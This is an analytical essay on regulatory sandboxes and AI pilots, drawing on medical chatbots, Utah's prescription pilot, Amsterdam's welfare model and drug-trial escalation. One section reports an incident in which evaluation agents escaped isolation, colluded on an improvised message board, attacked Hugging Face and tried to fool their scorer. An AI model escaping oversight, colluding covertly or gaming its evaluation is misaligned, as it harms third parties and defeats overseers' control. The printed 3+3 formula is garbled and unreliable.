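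An individual waiver suits a trial because the regulator can adapt the terms to one firm and watch that firm closely. But when 19 firms have waivers, customers can't easily tell which protections apply on which platform, and a new competitor can't read one set of rules to find out what it has to do. If regulators discover a new danger, they may have to amend 19 sets of terms.

This comes closest to the third kind of cost, rules fitted to the wrong cases. The terms suited a supervised trial of a single firm, but regulators kept using them for an established market. The sandbox contributed directly by giving regulators a workable substitute for general rules, which made writing those rules less urgent. But its platforms were not an easy case in every respect, because they held customers' money and could ruin people by losing it.

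Sarro's finding that regulators tended to act late on unfamiliar risks is weaker evidence against sandboxes, because regulators without a sandbox also overlook new risks and his study doesn't include any for comparison. The sandbox did not give Canada the early warning that supporters promise, but it may not have made regulators any slower.

Sarro also found that the regulators' efforts reduced the greatest danger to customers, which was that a platform's managers would steal their assets or fail to protect them. This had happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX, which collapsed in 2019, and it happened at FTX in 2022. Allen cites Sarro to support her doubts about sandboxes, including his inference that the Canadian experience lends "at least some weight" to fears that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. His own summary is more favourable to the regulators because they reduced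 the most serious risk.

AI regulators could fall into the same habit. If an authority agrees special terms with the developer of a hospital chatbot, it might extend them when the trial ends because no general standard is ready. Spain's guides to the AI Act carry less of this risk because the government can correct them for every provider at once.

### A chatbot that knows the answer

The clearest evidence of false confidence about AI comes from a randomised experiment led by Oxford researchers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested with 1,298 UK adults whether language models could help people decide what to do about a medical problem.

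Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

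They also gave the models the full scenarios with no person involved, and had another language model play the patient. The three kinds of test gave very different results:

| Who described the symptoms | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the model read the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A language model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
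| A member of the public | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

A regulator that saw only the first row would conclude that the models nearly always recognise what might be wrong. When real people used the models, the figure fell by at least 60 percentage points. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model.

The conversations help to explain the loss. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, well below their scores when they read the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also overlooked good suggestions. A model offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and users were not much better at picking the right ones.

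Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice people received. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 questions on the same conditions from a standard medical test. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients' scores only weakly predicted how well real users would choose a course of action, and did not predict how well those users would identify conditions.

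All of the easier tests had benign conditions, in the sense used for pilots, because they removed a source of failure present in ordinary use. The AI Airlock did something similar when it ran products on stored or synthetic data. The missing cases are those of worried people who don't know which symptom matters.

Participants who used the chatbots chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, so the experiment does not show that the chatbots made people's decisions more dangerous. The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms better or worse. The experiment measured how far an easy test could mislead an evaluator, but it did not examine any regulator or health service that had relied on one.

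Avoiding the mistake would not have cost much. The researchers collected their data in less than eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. Designing the scenarios and analysing the conversations also took skilled work, but a company that wanted to offer medical advice to millions could easily have afforded the harder test.

### Do newer models close the gap?

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ between August and October 2024. By late 2026 far more capable models had replaced them. Better medical knowledge would not help much if the main problem is what patients leave out, but a newer model might be better at asking for that information.

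In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined that step in July 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four scripts in which a patient starts with a vague or harmless-sounding message and reveals the danger later. In one, a patient who is throwing up suspects food poisoning, then reveals that they have diabetes and have skipped their insulin, which can be fatal.

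In nine of the 12 runs without special instructions, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered a single question. None of the three models' first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. The models did better later in the conversation, correcting patients' dangerous plans, such as going to sleep and waiting, in eight of nine runs.

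The exception was a patient whose first words were "chest hurt". All three models opened with emergency warnings and questions. This case looks the hardest to a layperson but was easy for the models, so an evaluator who tested only alarming messages would find the models careful and miss how they treat a serious illness that sounds minor.

Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, challenge risky plans, direct the patient to the right level of care and provide a summary for a doctor. Early self-care advice disappeared from all 12 runs. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient the most important question, about illness or medicines, in its first reply. A developer who measured only whether the chatbot asked questions before giving advice would report a complete success despite this omission.

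This was a small demonstration, with one run for each script, model and condition, and no real patients. It supports part of the explanation Bean and colleagues gave for the failures in 2024, but does not show how often people using the newer models reach the right answer. Hua and colleagues also cite a 2026 evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health failed to send more than half of emergencies to an emergency department. In that test, the chatbot had to choose from fixed answers and could not ask questions, so the test too differed from ordinary use, and its result could be too pessimistic.

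A direct replication would test people working with newer models. Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople Large Language Model Collaboration* lists a randomised trial in China designed to do this with DeepSeek. The trial compares people who use the model with people who use a search engine. It also covers how well the model does alone and what doctors would decide.

The gap does not appear with every kind of user. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with access to a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The tasks in the two experiments differed, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training. But medical students know which facts to report and can recognise a good suggestion, so a pilot that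 recruited them would probably give a misleading picture of how the public would fare. This would matter less to a hospital that planned to give the tool only to its doctors.

### What nobody has counted

To measure the downside of easy pilots, a researcher would have to compare regulation based on them with regulation based on hard ones. None of the evaluations that Allen reviews does this. The study of the UK's financial sandbox and one by Goo and Heo both looked at participating firms, and the latter found that sandboxes helped firms attract venture capital. These studies don't show whether the resulting rules protected anyone.

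Even a researcher with good records would face the selection problem again. Suppose five countries run pilots on hard cases, five use easy ones, and the first group later has fewer serious incidents. If the first group also had more inspectors, more cautious companies or better courts, any of these could explain the difference. Severe failures are also rare, so all ten countries might have none for several years, whichever kind of pilot they ran.

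The known cases are themselves a selective sample. Auditors examined Universal Credit closely because it was expensive and in trouble. There is little reason to investigate an easy trial that led to a good rule and no later problems. Studying famous failures therefore makes easy trials look more harmful than they usually are. It may also miss harms that nobody has noticed, such as those from a rule that works badly for people who rarely complain.

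Some of these costs are easier to measure than others. Researchers can measure lost time from dates and budgets. They can measure false confidence if the organisers publish a prediction before launch and someone checks it afterwards, as Allcott did with the energy-saving letters. For badly fitted rules, they could count the exemptions and amendments that followed a pilot, though some would reflect changes in the technology. Harm is the hardest to attribute, because researchers have to show both that the system caused it and that a better pilot would have led the regulator to act differently.

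Easy trials also take up time that regulators could have spent on other work. The 2019 report that Allen cites on the resources sandboxes need also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing, and more cheaply, through offices that advise innovative firms. If that also holds for AI, an authority that spends a year helping a low-risk product through a sandbox may learn little that it could not have learned in a few meetings, while the staff involved are unavailable for a harder case.

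The EU's national sandboxes could eventually provide better evidence, since up to 27 authorities will be applying the same law. To allow comparison, each authority would have to record the difficulty of its cases before testing and its conclusions afterwards. Researchers could then check those conclusions against the incidents and rule changes that followed. They would still have to allow for differences between countries, but they would no longer have to rely on the failures that auditors happened to examine.

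## When is it right to start with easy cases, and how can a pilot reach the hard ones?

Starting with easy cases makes sense while a method of oversight is still crude, provided the organisers later move on to harder cases or stop, depending on the results. Drug developers usually work this way, and Utah is trying it with an AI system that renews prescriptions. Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model on real applicants and then abandoned it.

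### The case for an easy start

An audit meant to catch dangerous errors in software before it goes on sale might miss 30% of them at first and 5% after a year of corrections. If the regulator starts with programs that rank emergency calls, and those programs contain 20 dangerous errors, the audit misses six. If the regulator spends the year correcting the audit on shift-planning software and then audits the emergency-call programs, it misses only one of the 20.

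That advantage depends on whether the emergency software goes on sale during the year. If it stays off the market, callers wait for something that might have helped them. If it is sold without an audit, all 20 errors get through, and the cautious start has made things worse.

Mistakes are also easier to correct at the beginning. A regulator can rewrite a confusing reporting form in an afternoon when 12 firms use it, but not after thousands have built their record-keeping around it. NIST's annotators often could not tell whether a chatbot had broken a rule about television plots, and it was better to discover that problem there than in a test involving instructions for a weapon.

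Early rounds can attract later participants too. In Allcott's study of energy-saving letters, investor-owned electricity suppliers mostly waited until others had shown that the programme worked. A firm with valuable trade secrets may likewise wait to see whether a sandbox protects its first participants' secrets.

The argument for starting with easy cases assumes that harder ones will follow. The UK's Universal Credit trial added six sites, but they took only the simplest claims. To prevent this, organisers need to set and follow an escalation rule, which is a condition fixed in advance for moving a pilot on to riskier cases or stopping it.

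### What decides the order in drug trials

Most new drugs go first to a few dozen healthy volunteers, who take small doses and then larger ones while doctors watch for side effects. Later trials enroll hundreds of patients, and then often thousands.

Doctors often give the first doses of a new cancer drug to people with advanced cancer whom standard treatment no longer helps, rather than to healthy volunteers. Many older cancer drugs kill dividing cells, including healthy ones, and can damage DNA, so a healthy person would run a serious risk for no medical benefit. The drug is at least as dangerous for the patients, but they have some chance of benefiting.

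The order in which groups are tested should therefore depend on who could gain enough to justify the risk, and on whether testing an easier group can answer the question. Testing a drug on healthy volunteers can show how fast the body clears it, but not whether it shrinks a tumour. Both considerations apply to AI. A patient whose local doctors can't diagnose a rare disease may gain more from an experimental diagnostic tool than someone with a good specialist nearby, so it could be reasonable to test that high-stakes case early. That reason doesn't apply to people whom police software wrongly identifies as suspects, because they gain nothing from the trial.

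A drug trial can be dangerous even when the volunteers are healthy. In London in March 2006, six healthy men received the first human doses of the antibody TGN1412, minutes apart. All six became critically ill within hours. An expert group that reported to the British government recommended leaving enough time between the first volunteers for a reaction in one to show before the next is dosed.

Cancer researchers have long used a simple escalation rule called the 3+3 design. They give three patients the same dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three has a severe side effect. Two or more severe side effects at one dose stop the increase. If each patient has a probability *p* of a severe side effect, the chance of moving to the higher dose is

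(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| Patients who would have a severe side effect | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule is crude, since it raises the dose about half the time even when 30% of patients would have a severe side effect. But anyone can calculate those odds before the trial begins and argue for a stricter rule. They can't calculate them if researchers say only that they will proceed "if the drug appears safe."

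### When the test does the damage

Hard tests can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal evaluations of how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and it deliberately reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

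OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

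Many of the agents had tasks with no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and a hard test needs to include an acceptable way to fail.

The problem had already appeared at an easier stage, during training in May and June, when agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the company opened a security incident after heavy agent activity caused an outage. It rebuilt the affected service and resumed the evaluations, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this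 as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

Developers should keep testing for dangerous abilities, because these models had them whether or not anyone measured them. The incident better supports an escalation rule with one person responsible for enforcing it. The rule could have required that person to be told of any unauthorised internet access during training and to halt the next stage. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the main model's weights, delayed some training and promised stronger isolation and monitoring.

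### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals has a public, staged plan. The company Doctronic runs the system, which went live in January 2026, according to TechTarget. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label or bottle, and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The system then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

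The approved list excludes controlled substances. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company also left out all injectable drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published by JAMA Health Forum, counts 192 permitted drugs and calls the safeguards meaningful.

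Some of those drugs are risky. The list in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Too much of either can cause serious bleeding, and a gap in treatment can lead to a stroke. The list also includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can be dangerous for someone who has developed heart disease since starting it. Although the task is routine, a mistake with one of these drugs could be fatal.

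The agreement loosens the doctors' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This is only part of an escalation rule. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but gives no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that phase one must show "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but doesn't define the term. The state can change or cancel the pilot at any time, but outsiders can't tell which result would make it do so.

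The number of patients limits what each phase can establish. If none of the first 250 patients receives a seriously harmful renewal, the state can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.2%. If there are still none after 1,250 patients, that limit falls to about 0.24%, which would still allow up to 240 serious errors in a programme with 100,000 patients. In phase three, each of those errors would have only a 5–10% chance of being reviewed by a doctor.

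#### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Where the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The system passed the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

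At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those recommendations, and about 22 would have neither doctor's approval. The system would also be overcautious in about 87 cases. The actual sample was small, so these numbers illustrate the rates and are not a count of patients.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because a second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send a random selection of approved renewals to a second doctor. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

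Agreement rates can also miss errors caused by incomplete information. The doctors judged each case from the information the system had collected, so if it never asked about a new heart problem, both could approve the same dangerous renewal. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to work independently. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. This is encouraging evidence about the system's judgement, but it does not answer the objection because it is still only a measure of agreement.

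About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of a serious safety incident. The company's analysis rated the risk in the disputed cases no higher than minor to moderate. Outside red-teamers found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

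#### Whether Utah acts on what it learns

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter complaining that nobody had consulted the board and recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a fair answer about the immediate danger to patients, but it didn't address the plan to remove those doctors later.

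The state changed the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should require access to a patient's health record from an ordinary clinic. The slides for the board list better access to records, outside validation of the data, and the removal of one drug among the improvements. The office and the board also set up a joint working group.

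Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one. The state may have been applying its safety condition strictly, or too few patients may have enrolled. Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. If the state has accepted the smaller check, it has weakened the rule before phase two has begun.

In autumn 2026 Utah allowed a different company, Nolla Health, to test an AI system that issues first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system that prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne, but no oral drugs and nothing for severe acne. Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the system issues them, and then review a weekly sample. The state has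 given the AI more authority in a field where mistakes do less damage. This is a sensible step, but good results with acne cream would be little evidence that AI can safely issue first prescriptions for blood thinners.

### Amsterdam stops

Amsterdam tested a harder case, a model called Smart Check that scored welfare applications and flagged those that officials should investigate for possible fraud or mistakes. A wrongly flagged applicant could face an intrusive investigation while waiting for money to live on, and people who apply for welfare have little choice about dealing with the city.

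In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a reconstruction of the project. The city had chosen a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, excluded characteristics such as nationality and gender from its inputs, hired outside reviewers and tested the model for bias. People, not the model, carried out the investigations. The city had also consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

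Early tests on past cases found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city ran the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The pilot also did not show that the model was better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

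A trial on old records would have missed this fault, because the correction had worked on them. The live pilot exposed it but caused some unnecessary investigations, and a full launch would have caused many more. Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check also shows that a hard pilot can be useful even if the system is never launched. The city could stop and continue with its caseworkers, whereas Universal Credit's managers had a national launch date and savings targets to defend.

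### How to bring in severe cases

Organisers can reserve places for severe uses and invite developers to fill them. This makes the programme smaller, because each difficult product takes staff time that could have gone to several simple ones. Spain's limit of two places per sector is the closest thing to a test of this approach in AI. The limit spread places across legal categories, but the pilot had no police system because nobody applied with one. Organisers therefore need to invite developers as well as reserve places, and they should choose which uses to include by the harm a failure could do, not by legal category.

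Sampling by risk level works inside a pilot that already contains some severe cases. Say that Doctronic's system handles 1,000 renewals a month in phase three and 50 of them are for blood thinners or heart-rhythm drugs. A 5% random sample would include two or three of those 50. If doctors instead reviewed all 50 and another 50 chosen at random from the rest, they would do 100 reviews, which is 10% of the total and still within the agreement's range. The state could combine the results in their true proportions:

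overall error rate = 0.05 × rate for the riskier drugs + 0.95 × rate for the others

Because every kind of renewal has a chance of being selected, this design satisfies the overlap condition for patients in the programme. It costs little, and survey statisticians have used it for decades. It can't help with patients or companies that never enter.

Simulation can reach cases that would be too dangerous to try on people. Actors, for example, can play patients who leave out the important symptom. But in the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots, simulated patients were poor predictors of how real users fared, so organisers should compare a simulation with some real cases before relying on it. Simulated attacks must also be securely isolated, as the OpenAI incident showed, and early budgets may omit that cost.

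Limited protection from penalties can persuade firms to pilot products they would otherwise hold back. Utah's agreement suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules as long as Doctronic keeps to its terms, but an injured patient can still sue. The EU's sandboxes similarly protect firms from fines but not from claims for damages. This is better than a general immunity, which would leave injured patients to bear their own losses. Utah's slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots, so companies evidently find the offer attractive, but the slides don't show whether the protection brought in riskier products or just more of them.

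Publishing the names of firms that declined an invitation would take almost no effort and would at least show who was missing. It could also embarrass a small firm that had no staff to spare, so the list should include each firm's reason. Publicity alone may not persuade a large company to take part. In July 2025, for example, Meta openly refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and defended its decision as a matter of legal principle.

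Incident reporting after a pilot catches some harms that the pilot was too small to detect. US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, too few to show whether the vaccine was the cause. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the same problem, and health officials suspended use of the vaccine. The reports led the makers of its two main successors to run trials with more than 60,000 infants each, enough to detect such a risk.

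Reporting works less well when nobody connects the harm with the product. A job applicant, for example, never learns that a ranking program put them last. Doctronic must report every complaint and any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who has a stroke may not think to tell the company that renewed the prescription. For harms like these, a regulator would have to look for cases itself, for instance by comparing hospital records of patients who used the system with those of similar patients who didn't.

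### Compulsion and candour

None of these remedies reaches a firm determined to stay out. Banking regulators faced that problem in 2009, during the financial crisis, and required the 19 largest American bank groups to estimate their losses in a deeper recession, with no option to decline. They published each bank's results and told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion more in capital. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short but not by how much.

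Making a test compulsory stops firms from opting out, but the test can still be too easy. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks, and only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the cost of supporting its banks had helped push the country into an international rescue. The test had allowed for only limited losses on government bonds, although a government default was the main worry at the time.

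A compulsory AI test would face extra difficulties. Banks report losses and capital in money, but the harm a hiring tool or an AI agent might do has no comparable unit. Developers might train their models on the questions, and some models may detect that they are being tested. A closer precedent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires important financial firms to let testers attack their live systems at least every three years. The largest banks must use outside testers. The attacks imitate known criminals, and the firm's own managers prepare for accidents, so the law covers severe cases, determined attackers and unwilling firms. It is expensive, and it applies to organisations that supervisors already know well.

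Critics object that companies are less candid when they are forced to take part. A company that joins voluntarily may show a regulator its worst failure and ask for advice, whereas one under orders may have its lawyers check every answer and offer nothing it wasn't asked for. The objection is serious because overseers often need to know why something failed, and staff can hide that more easily than a test score.

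But when access is voluntary, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if the company is being open. OpenAI invited the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that, apart from what the report notes, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they worried their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

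American aviation combines the two approaches. Airlines must report accidents, which official investigators examine, while pilots and other staff can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could likewise compel firms to take part, keep records and report serious harm, while protecting people who explain honest mistakes. Aviation staff have had decades to learn to trust their system, so a new regulator should expect fewer people to report their mistakes at first.

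### What current law requires

The main laws on the most capable models rely heavily on disclosure and incident reports:

| Rules | Testing by outsiders | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors, but need not use any | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
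| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No general duty to use outside testers | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories must use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts | Without undue delay, for the riskiest general-purpose models |

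California's law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, including models the public may never see. However, an incident counts as a reportable loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would have to be reportable on other grounds, such as the agent having deceived its developer to get around monitoring. A reporting rule meant to provide early warnings should also cover escapes that cause no harm.

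The EU code comes closest to requiring outside tests of severe risks. A company that signs it can skip independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Both exceptions are reasonable, though the second could become common while qualified evaluators are scarce. Companies that refuse to sign must still meet the Act's requirements for evaluating their models, including adversarial testing.

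The AI Office can evaluate models from both signatories and non-signatories. It can demand access to a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk on a European scale. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. This is the clearest legal route to a developer that would never volunteer, but the office has to choose its cases and has few staff to test models.

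The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents after a product goes on sale, and its sandboxes offer the limited protection from fines. None of the laws in the table reserves pilot places for the most severe uses or makes authorities publish who declined to take part. A national authority could do both without a new law, since it already has to choose among applicants and report on its sandbox every year.
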